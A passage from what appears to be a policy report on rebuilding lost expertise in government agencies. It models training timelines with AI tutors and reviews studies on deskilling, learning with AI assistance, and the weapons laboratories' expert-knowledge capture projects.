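The same calculation can estimate how much time an agency saves by retraining a veteran whose skill has decayed instead of training a recruit. Assume that she needs half of the recruit's courses and half of his casework, and no hiring time because she is already on the staff. She would need 6 + 21 = 27 months without a tutor and 17 with the same tutor, while the recruit needs 40 even in the most generous row of the table. One half is a guess, but with any figure close to it an agency gains more by keeping these veterans than by buying a tutor for their replacements. It should also retrain them soon, because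 their remaining skill is unlikely to grow.

Trainees can do useful work before they finish training. Air traffic controllers qualify on one position at a time, and a trainee tax examiner can handle simple returns long before she can handle a multinational's. A claim that AI tutors cut training to "months instead of years" may hold for the first useful work but not for full competence, and it is easy to misread unless it specifies which.

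### When supervisors are scarce

The table follows one recruit who always has a supervisor. That assumption is generous after departures like those at the IRS in 2025, because when senior staff leave, the agency loses some of its capacity to train others as well as their knowledge.

Suppose that an agency needs 40 new examiners and has ten seniors left, each of whom can supervise two trainees. Only 20 recruits can do casework at a time. The first 20 finish after 60 months, and the other 20 can't begin their casework until then, so the last of them finishes after 102 months. The effects of the tutor now look rather different:

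| Change | Months until all 40 are ready | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | none |
| Courses halved | 96 | 6% |
| Courses halved and a third of casework replaced | 68 | 33% |
| No faster learning, but each senior can supervise four | 60 | 41% |

The gain from shorter courses almost disappears, because the second group spends the time it saved waiting for a supervisor. Replacing casework helps as much as before, because it shortens both groups' time with the seniors. The best result comes from a tutor that takes over some of the seniors' work, even though nobody learns faster. If it answered routine questions and gave first comments on drafts, each senior might be able to supervise four trainees, and all 40 could start together.

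Using AI tutoring to halve the senior attention each trainee gets may be the most realistic case for AI in a depleted office, but it is also the least tested. Recruits would lose some of the moments, such as a senior shrugging at a flagged file, that teach them what the office regards as normal. The Navy's small study halls are a weak precedent because they supplemented an exceptionally expensive tutor, and the recruits did not go on to do work like tax auditing.

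Losing seniors can delay a rebuild by more than a tutor saves. If three of the ten retire before training begins, the agency has 14 places instead of 20, so it needs three rounds of casework and the last recruit finishes after 144 months. That adds 42 months, while the tutor saved 34 by halving the courses and replacing a third of the casework. The agency could avoid most of the delay by letting examiners supervise as soon as they qualify, but then people with five years' experience would be passing on a standard they had only just learned. It could also pay the three to stay, which is likely to be cheaper.

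Without any seniors, the casework can't start, whatever the value of *a*. The schedule would then depend on how many examiners the agency could borrow, and for how long.

### What agencies have tried so far

Little real data exists to replace these invented figures. No tax agency, inspectorate or court seems to have published a measured result from teaching its examiners with an AI tutor. Neither the training in California's agreement with Anthropic nor the pilot with computer support staff provides one.

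The evidence gap is wider for veterans. No trial appears to have retrained people whose skills had faded through reliance on automation, some with an AI tutor and some without, and compared how long they took. The closest case is the Finnish accountants, who relearned from colleagues, courses, consultants and an old program's files. An agency could run such a trial fairly cheaply. It would need only a few dozen examiners whose skills had faded, a stock of closed cases, and a test taken without AI at the start, after the course and some months later.

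## Whether skill learned with AI lasts when the AI is switched off

Until an agency runs such a trial, the best evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have taught or helped people with AI and then tested them without it. Some did worse than people who had never had AI, and some did better. Much seems to depend on whether the AI did the work or helped the learner do it, though few researchers have randomly assigned people to one or the other.

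### Losses after a quarter of an hour

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, from single subtractions to three-step calculations. One group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a panel beside the problem. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the correct answer at once. The other group had no help. Then the panel disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on three more problems alone.

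People who had used the AI solved 57% of these last problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. They also skipped more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the gap. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The analysis left out 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 who had it, which suggests that more weak solvers remained in the AI group. For the replication, the researchers gave everybody three easy problems before the AI appeared and based exclusions on those scores. They also gave the comparison group a panel with solutions people had already seen, and removed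 it at the same time as the AI. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

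The replication gives the best estimate of the loss with fractions, a gap of six percentage points (effect size 0.20). The difference in skipping could be due to chance. The six-point gap may reflect missed practice rather than damage, since the comparison group had just worked through 11 problems unaided. Most adults learned fractions at school and seldom use them, so this work is closer to relearning than most studies of AI and learning.

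After the replication, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and the 12% who had not used the AI solved 89%, so the loss was concentrated among those who had mainly asked for answers.

But people chose these habits themselves, so the habits may not explain the differences in scores. Those who ignored the AI solved the problems alone, as the comparison group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, though with only 37 of them, chance may also have played a part. Their scores on the three easy problems had not differed reliably from anyone else's, but such a short test could easily miss a difference. People who asked for hints may also have been stronger than those who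 asked for answers, so the experiment can't show that telling everyone to ask for hints would close the gap.

Participants also had little at stake, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. An examiner whose promotion depended on a test would have more reason to keep trying. The unaided problems came straight after the AI disappeared, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the loss would last for hours or days, or whether months of daily use would add to it.

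### Students who kept part of their gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Randomly chosen students could use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they had open in a browser tab. All the students then took a short test without help, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

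Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, an effect size of 0.21. Both groups had spent the same amount of time learning, so extra study time does not explain the gain. The students with AI spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching.

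Several differences could explain why AI helped these students but hurt Liu's participants. The students knew that they would be tested and that their performance affected their pay. They were also learning unfamiliar facts and concepts, which they could get from a good explanation, whereas people solving fractions mostly needed practice. If this last difference is the reason, an AI system might quickly teach an experienced examiner how a cryptocurrency exchange works, but be less useful for teaching her to notice which return looks wrong.

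Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Graders rated the essays of those who had it do the work 1.5 standard deviations above the comparison group's, but a week later, writing unaided, those students scored slightly below that group. They also chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT, and there were probably only about seven of them, so their results illustrate the difference between output and learning but don't measure it well.

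Students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who had been allowed it guessed 3 points, which was close. A manager who plans AI training before any of the staff have tried it may be just as optimistic.

In a college physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison, between an AI tutor and active classroom teaching, in which students work on problems during the lesson. They reported that students learned more from the tutor in less time. Contractor and Reyes point out that such trials measure what AI adds over a particular alternative, and that students in this one chose how long to spend. These limits matter less to an employer, who has to choose between a tutor and a class anyway.

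### Hints, answers and effort

Bastani and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether it matters how an AI system is set up. They gave high school students in Turkey one of two versions of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for mathematics practice. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other gave hints designed by teachers and held back the solutions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the plain version raised grades during practice by 48% but lowered them by 17% on later exams without AI. The version with hints also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades.

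This is better evidence for hints than Liu's comparison, because the researchers assigned the versions. But the hints only prevented a loss. On the exam taken without AI, students whose tutor gave hints did about as well as students who had practised without AI. An office that wants to rebuild its skills faster needs a tutor that works better than practice without AI.

Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments, including this one, in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same AI tool more actively and then tested them.

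| What the researchers changed | Effect on the later test |
|---|---|
| The AI gave hints and withheld answers | +0.18 |
| Learners followed a structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Learners had to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Learners received written guidance on using the AI | +0.22 |
| Learners received written guidance, in another experiment | No gain, though they pasted in fewer questions |
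| The AI gave step-by-step support | No clear difference from ChatGPT |

Four of the six changes helped, mostly modestly, and the two kinds of written guidance had different results. An agency therefore can't assume that its tutor will teach well just because it has been instructed to ask questions or because staff have read a page of advice.

The changes that worked seem to have kept learners thinking about the problem. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese secondary students who used AI lost exam marks mainly if they were among the fastest to finish their homework. Those who took as long as students without AI scored the same. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI scored worse on average on a later quiz taken without AI. Developers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who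 had it write or debug the code scored far lower. Again, neither study randomly assigned how people used AI, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment was small.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to vary people's reliance on AI by charging for help with logic puzzles. Participants had to put six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone for up to eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to two of the three groups, then alone again. Each request revealed where one object belonged and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, which reduced their bonus. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.

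People in the group with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those who paid more. All three groups got faster, as people do with puzzles, but to different degrees:

| Group | Correctly placed objects per minute, gain from first to last phase |
|---|---|
| No help available | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

The order is what sceptics would expect, but with 124 people the differences could be due to chance. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, though people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 92 for those who had had none. People who spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle working alone before asking for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues took this into account, the number of requests made no clear difference.

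This somewhat supports having a tutor wait until the examiner has committed to an answer. Chess research offers another way to keep her thinking. According to Wu and colleagues, Poulidis and colleagues (2025) showed that AI's effect on players depended on whether it told them what to do or only directed their attention. A tutor could similarly tell a recruit that a return deserves a second look and leave him to find out why.

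### Programmers who qualify without AI

Experiments that last less than an hour can't show what years of practice with AI do to a skill. From 2018 to 2025, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve problems and enter contests. Some had qualified for the finals of two international competitions, which are held in person under supervision and don't allow AI.

Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in how people practised. Someone who gets code from an AI system should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections. Among users who had not reached the international finals, those who showed these signs more strongly gained less in the site's ratings after ChatGPT came out. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs went with a gain about 18 points smaller, roughly 6% of the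 average. Among users who had reached the finals, the link was weaker and could be due to chance.

Among qualifiers who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice moved further towards the AI pattern before the university competition tended to be on teams that scored higher there. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filtered out people who had AI do their practice for them, leaving those who used it to practise harder.

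That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, and Yao can't rule out that part of the pattern reflects skill. The ratings come from unsupervised online contests. The site banned AI during contests only in September 2024 and doesn't enforce the ban, so some people's ratings may include the AI's ability. The link with scores at the university finals was also uncertain, since it had about a one in twenty chance of arising if there were no real connection.

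Yao gives two reasons why an exam without AI might be associated with better use of AI. The exam may only pick out people who already use AI well, or expecting it may change how people practise. If it only picks people out, a tax agency with few applicants would reject some of them and still have unfilled jobs. If expecting the exam changes how people practise, announcing it on recruits' first day could improve the whole intake.

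### Lawyers and doctors

Experienced staff may respond differently from students. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave practising patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months, then set them a task without it. Yao reports that senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better on this task than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Autor and colleagues think the assistant sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The seniors' result is encouraging for a veteran examiner, since drafting a patent also takes judgement, but the seniors were improving a skill they still used, and the examiner's has faded.

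The best-known evidence of professionals getting worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy late in 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The software switched on and off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without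 it. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software was introduced, these doctors found adenomas in six more of every 100 unaided examinations than they did afterwards. With it switched on, they found them in 25.3% of examinations, which was below their original unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have overstated how much the software helps, because the doctors doing the unaided examinations had got used to working with it.

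The study compared the same centres before and after they introduced the software, so anything else that changed could have caused the fall. The largest change was in workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have worked faster, but the study had no record of how long each examination took. The patients also differed. The fall appeared at all four centres and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the study had no comparison centre without the software.

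Three months is also a short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, the doctors could still see the growths but were looking less carefully, and they might recover within weeks without the software. The study couldn't test this because it ended while the centres were still using the software. Doctors also found no fewer advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, averaging about 0.06 per examination in both periods.

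Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no such loss in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which followed one hospital in Yokohama for three years from January 2021. Half of its examination rooms had detection software. The researchers classed doctors as strong detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived, and as weak detectors otherwise. In rooms without the software, the strong detectors improved over time and the weak ones stayed about the same. With the software, both groups found more adenomas.

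*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal that published the Japanese study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use of the software does not deskill doctors. It notes that the work came from one hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the software. It also describes the Polish loss as greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in the Polish study were very experienced. The Japanese study shares the main weakness of the Polish one. No group of doctors worked for three years without the software, so the strong detectors might have improved anyway. The researchers also analysed only 4,712 of the hospital's 18,962 patients, because the study's rules excluded most of them.

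A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports a more worrying result. Doctors in rooms without the software found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. But cancers are usually easier to see than tiny growths, so it would be surprising if doctors with the software overlooked more than half of them. The patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed in ways the researchers did not match. Even so, the result counts against treating the overall detection rate as a full measure of skill. A tax agency that judged its examiners by how many errors they found could similarly miss that they were finding more small errors and fewer large frauds.

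Both studies may be right, since they covered different lengths of time and the doctors worked under different conditions. Their results differ most for strong performers, who improved in Yokohama, while in Poland rates fell furthest at the centres where they started highest. Some of that fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. A trial could settle more of this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then swapping the groups, and testing them before and after each swap. Budzyń and colleagues call for such a trial.

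### Doctors who train with AI

Trainees in colonoscopy do better while AI software is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which trainees with the software had a detection rate 13 percentage points higher than those without it, a relative gain of 41%. Beginners gained most. A 2026 review of similar trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, also compares examinations with the software on and off. These figures don't show how well trainees who had used the software would do without it.

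Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with detection software to doctors who had trained without it, once all of them were working independently and unaided. Those who had trained with it did better on measures of quality. Veeva's *The implementation of computer aided detection in training*, a registry entry for the study, lists a total of 6,000 patients, with 1,000 procedures from each doctor.

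This is evidence against never-skilling, and the thousand procedures per doctor make it more informative than a quiz straight after a lesson. But there were only six doctors, so one unusually careful doctor among those who trained with the software could account for much of the difference, however many patients each doctor saw. The study also used existing records, so the researchers had not assigned the doctors to either kind of training.

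A randomised trial at the University of Thessaly in Greece, *Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, began in February 2026 with a planned ten trainees. It will measure the proportion of adenomas they miss, once at the end of the first year and again after the groups swap. Random assignment makes it a fairer comparison than Orzeszko's, but with ten trainees it can detect only a large difference.

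Research on radiologists and surgeons suggests how a skill might fail to develop. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with breast scans in which doctors became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected computer support. This lapse in attention can begin before the computer has given any help. Beane (2019) found that surgical robots put the expert in control at a console and left trainees with less to do. The approved ways of learning stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to practise. A tax recruit who only watches the model rank returns is in a similar position and can't count on finding another way to learn.

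### What carries over to examiners

Most of the experiments were much shorter than an examiner's training. Liu's participants used AI for about 15 minutes, Wu's for 20 and Contractor and Reyes's for 35. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before the last test, but Liu and Wu tested people immediately afterwards. Someone who loses a few points after one session may recover by the next morning or lose more with every week of AI use, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

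The learners were also mostly beginners, or people doing tasks they had no professional reason to master, so their results apply better to the recruit than to the veteran. The studies of doctors and lawyers are closer to the veteran's case, but their results conflict. The doctors and lawyers also kept using their skills to some extent, so these studies can't show how quickly an AI tutor would bring back a skill that had already faded.

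The studies also used older models, which limits what they show about gains more than what they show about losses. Bastani used GPT-4, Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o, and Liu used GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. A newer tutor may explain better and follow an instruction to hold back answers more reliably. But Liu's AI already had the correct solutions, and Wu's simulated one never made a mistake. Bad advice therefore did not cause the losses in Liu's experiments or the smaller gains in Wu's, and a more accurate assistant would not prevent them. It might make them worse, because people have less reason to think about a problem when the AI almost always gets it right.

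The effects are small, so one office would struggle to detect them. A study needs nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss like the one in Liu's replication, which had an effect size of 0.20. An agency with 20 examiners in each group could expect to detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger. A trial with a few dozen veterans might therefore show whether a tutor greatly shortened their relearning, but it would probably miss a small loss of unaided skill. To detect a small loss, several agencies could pool their results, or one agency could test each examiner several times on many cases.

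People can differ widely even when the average loss is small. Some of the junior patent lawyers seem to have learned faster with AI and others not to have learned at all, and the average showed no gain. An agency that looked only at its recruits' average could conclude that the tutor was harmless even though a few of them had fallen well behind, so it should look at each recruit's unaided results.

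### Advice on working without AI

Professional bodies have given little specific advice on how much people should practise without AI. European endoscopists' guidelines warned of deskilling as early as 2019, according to Budzyń and colleagues, but a hospital can't tell from such a warning how many unaided examinations a doctor should do each month, or what to do if her results fall. The American Gastroenterological Association has made no recommendation on whether doctors should use detection software, according to a review of the Polish study by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025).

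Aviation has gone further, probably because its automation is older. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Universities are starting to decide when students should work without AI. Yao reports that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested in 2026 that students could use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment does not allow it. A tax agency could do the same by allowing AI in training but not in an exam on unfamiliar returns.

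A skills exam shows whether a skill is there but does little to maintain it, and regular days without AI may not be enough to maintain it either. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations unaided after the software arrived, and their detection rate on those still fell, though the software may not have been the cause. The doctors in Yokohama also worked both with and without AI, and their detection rate did not fall.

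Practice days without AI may lack feedback. A doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out, so she practices without being corrected. A tax agency could provide correction on those days by having auditors practice on closed audits, where the results are already known.

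## How much expert judgement past capture projects preserved

A closed audit file records what an examiner decided, but it often leaves out what made her suspicious and which explanations she ruled out. An agency that wants a tutor to teach that reasoning has to record it before she leaves. The US nuclear weapons laboratories tried this in the 1990s, with far more money than most inspectorates could spend.

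### The weapons designers' tapes

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and was no longer designing new ones. The engineers who knew the existing weapons best were retiring, and their successors would probably never see one tested. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the laboratories were bringing retired designers back for taped interviews, hoping to learn details that blueprints could not supply.

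Sandia National Laboratories, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, taped the most. According to its press release *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge*, which the Hindustan Times dates to June 1996, weapons engineer Keith Johnstone usually interviewed a specialist together with one or two colleagues, because he found that their conversation showed how they had solved problems. He asked why they had made their choices, what had failed, and what might have worked with better technology. Sessions lasted two hours, and some people gave as many as 20 hours in total. By the time of the release, about 50 people had recorded some 350 hours of tape.

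Two years later, auditors visited six sites that design or build the weapons. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of Energy's Efforts to Preserve the Knowledge Base Needed* (1998) describes what each had done:

| Site | What it had recorded | Estimated cost | What it planned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | Over 870 tapes of 132 discussions | $4.5 million | 60 more tapes, all searchable from a desktop computer |
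| Los Alamos | About 24 panel discussions on tape | $400,000 | No conversion to digital form |
| Livermore | About 200 hours of taped interviews | Not stated | Desktop search |
| Pantex | Video at first, then interviews written up on paper | Not stated | More interviews on paper |
| Y-12 | A finished project on nuclear safety, hazardous materials and critical production processes | Not stated | An archive of records, for which it had no money |
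| Kansas City | Pilot projects only | Not stated | To wait for direction from headquarters |

Sandia had spent about $34,000 per discussion and Los Alamos about $17,000. Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles the warheads, gave up video because its officials believed the tapes added too little useful information. Its needs also differed from the laboratories'. A few months earlier, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998), an independent federal body, had separated knowledge that staff needed at once, such as how to take a warhead apart safely at Pantex, from knowledge about work that had stopped, such as underground testing. A technician can find the next step in a procedure faster on a page than on a tape.

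The auditors complained mainly that nobody was in charge, so each site had chosen its own methods and priorities. They counted tapes, documents and dollars, but did not test whether watching the tapes helped anyone do the work better. The Safety Board had addressed usefulness more directly, telling the department that interviews would be fruitful only if the interviewers asked structured questions and involved the people who would eventually use the answers.

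### A decade without viewers

Sandia's team had promised the people it interviewed that a new generation of engineers would be able to use the material from their desks, so it built software that linked typed transcripts to the video. Searching for a word led to the moment somebody said it. The team later bought a commercial system. *Application makes video library manageable with keywords* (Lisagor, 2000) reports that the system's speech recognition normally caught only 15% to 18% of the words, so staff kept typing transcripts. That article is mostly about films of emergency exercises, but Datamation reports that the taped interviews went into the same library.

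The search tools did not get people to watch the videos. *Knowledge Management and Preservation in Selected Long-Term Activities* (McMahon, 2019), a presentation by a Sandia manager, states that more than 1,500 hours of video sat on the laboratory's classified network for over a decade, "available but unused". Watching it all would have taken one person about 37 working weeks. In 2012 retired staff went through the recordings, picked out passages of five to ten minutes, sorted them by subject, and put them on an internal site modelled on YouTube.

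This repair depended on people who could still tell which ten minutes of a recording mattered. Retirees could do that in 2012 because many had done the same work as the people on the tapes. An inspectorate that records its veterans but postpones the editing may have nobody left who can do it.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what younger engineers learned from the clips. In a similar Sandia project on nuclear waste, experts give talks and interviews, and staff can search the transcripts and open the documents the experts mention. Sandia Lab News reports about 2,000 visits a month from the programme's 180 staff, or about 11 each. People evidently use material that is current and easy to search, but the visits don't show that it improves their decisions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Knowledge Management* claims the project could "reduce or eliminate any negative impacts" when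 experts retire, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### A test that had already been done

The clearest case of preserved material changing a decision involves written records from the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of American weapons until 1989. Its papers later went to Los Alamos. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, many of the staff planning a set of experiments there did not know that Rocky Flats had already performed them. Former Rocky Flats employees remembered the experiments, and archivists found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes. The laboratory redirected a $2.5 million test to something else.

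The archive held the answer, but someone had to remember that it existed. A few years later those former employees might have retired too, and the laboratory would have paid for the test. Even ordinary records were incomplete. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2014) reports that, sixteen years after the first audit, the Energy Department's inspector general found that the government still did not consistently keep complete drawings, specifications and manufacturing records for each weapon.

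Sometimes the experts never had the missing knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a material used in one type of warhead. When the government needed to make it again in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and many of the people who had run it had retired. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (Los Alamos, 2009) explains that the original material owed its properties to an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the new plant's cleaner process removed. The first producers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them could not have revealed this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the government has since solved the problem and that the new material is at least as good as the old, so an organisation with enough money can sometimes recover what it failed to record.

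It is harder to say whether the designers' judgement survived as a whole. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, describes the weapons programme as remarkably healthy nearly fifteen years after the last test, although many experienced designers had left. This counts against the gloomier reading of MacKenzie and Spinardi. But the laboratories certified the weapons every year without a nuclear test, so nobody could check their confidence the way a tax agency can check an examiner against closed audits. One senior engineer told the anthropologist that younger staff might not be able to carry out a test if asked.

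The laboratories no longer present recording as a substitute for working with an expert. *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes new videos for recruits at Los Alamos, where 646 people retired and 3,353 joined in two years. Trinity Overmyer, who leads the recording team, says that a machinist with 40 years' experience knows "how a part smells when it's right", and that newcomers learn such things only through hands-on work with others. *The knowledge issue* (Kritter, 2026) also describes mentors as the source of lessons that manuals and databases don't contain.

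### Interviewing experts about their decisions

Johnstone's conversations were fairly free. Psychologists have developed a more disciplined approach called cognitive task analysis, which covers several ways of interviewing and observing experts to find out what they decide while they work, and on what evidence. Versions differ, but an analyst who wanted to learn how a tax examiner picks out suspicious restaurants might proceed like this:

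1. He reads the manual and a few closed files, so that he can follow her answers and knows what recruits learn already.
2. He asks her for some difficult returns that she handled herself, because people remember a particular case better than they can describe their work in general.
3. He takes her through each return in order and stops wherever she made a choice. He asks what she noticed, what else she considered, and what would have made her drop the matter.
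4. He changes the facts. If the restaurant had opened only last year, would she still have asked for the suppliers' invoices?
5. He writes up the steps, decisions and reasons, and she corrects them. He does the same separately with two or three of her colleagues, then combines the accounts and asks them to discuss the points on which they disagree.
6. He turns the result into exercises and tries them on a recruit. If the recruit gets stuck, the account probably has a gap there.

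The third step partly answers Polanyi's objection. The examiner may be unable to list what she relies on, but she can often say why she asked for one document and not another.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach. They filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck, then compared the lessons with a master list drawn up from structured interviews. On average the surgeons omitted 71% of the 14 points of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions. Richard Clark, a co-author who developed one widely used version of cognitive task analysis, has often said that experts leave out about 70% when they describe their work.

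The surgeons left out some steps unintentionally, because they had done the operation so often that they no longer noticed them, much as Clancey's physicians had stopped going through the reasons for their rules. In the interviews, a typical surgeon described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% after the analyst's structured questions, so a third was still missing.

Interviewing several experts should close much of that gap. If three people each left out a third of the steps, and their omissions were unrelated, only about 4% of the steps would be missing from all three accounts. But experts probably overlook many of the same steps, since they learned them in similar ways. The study's master list came from surgeons too, so anything that none of them mentioned, like the impurity in Fogbank, would not count as an omission.

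Training based on cognitive task analysis interviews works better than training based on what experts volunteer. In a 2004 experiment, Velmahos and colleagues taught 26 new surgical trainees to place a catheter in a large vein. Trainees whose course drew on such interviews later completed 12.6 of 14 steps on a checklist, compared with 7.5 for those taught in the usual way. Researchers who pooled trials from several fields in 2013 found an average effect size of 0.87, enough to move a learner from the 50th percentile to about the 81st.

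That is somewhat more than the 0.6 or so that tutoring systems usually achieve, and the two gains might partly add up, because one comes from what the course contains and the other from how it is taught. But there were few trials, and the effect varied a great deal with the method of interviewing and the kind of training. Many of the tasks studied, such as placing a catheter, also have an agreed right way to do them, whereas two good examiners may disagree about which tax returns to open.

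### What the best support agents passed on

An office can also skip the interviews and train a model on its experts' work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied one such case in *Generative AI at Work*. A large software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and taught it to favour the patterns that distinguished the best agents. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting for it. The study covered 5,172 agents.

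With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled gained about 30%, while the most experienced and skilled worked only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The weaker agents' messages also became more like strong agents' messages. People had picked up the best agents' habits without ever working beside them, and without anyone writing the habits down as rules.

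These figures measure people working with the AI on, so, like the tax examiner's 85 returns, they could reflect the AI's help rather than anything people learned. But the researchers also looked at how agents coped when the system went down. Agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than before they had it. There was little sign of this in outages soon after the introduction, but it was clear in later ones, which suggests that the agents had learned something in the months between.

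This is the best evidence so far that people can absorb expertise from a model that learned it from other people's work. The evidence is limited, though, because the outages were occasional and the measure was speed. Support agents also get quick feedback that examiners lack, and an office that judged examiners by speed would give them credit for hastily passing a false return. The veterans' loss of quality matters too, because an oversight body would rely on them to notice when the model was wrong.

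### Learning chess from a program

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Any chess concepts it learned that people didn't know had therefore never been part of human expertise. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe trying to teach some of these concepts to human players.

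AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that accompanied the moves it preferred but not those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in other positions. They also dropped concepts that human games could account for.

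Four of the world's leading grandmasters then each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions and how it predicted the game would continue. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set. Nobody had given them a definition of any concept, though they sometimes offered their own explanation of the idea behind a move.

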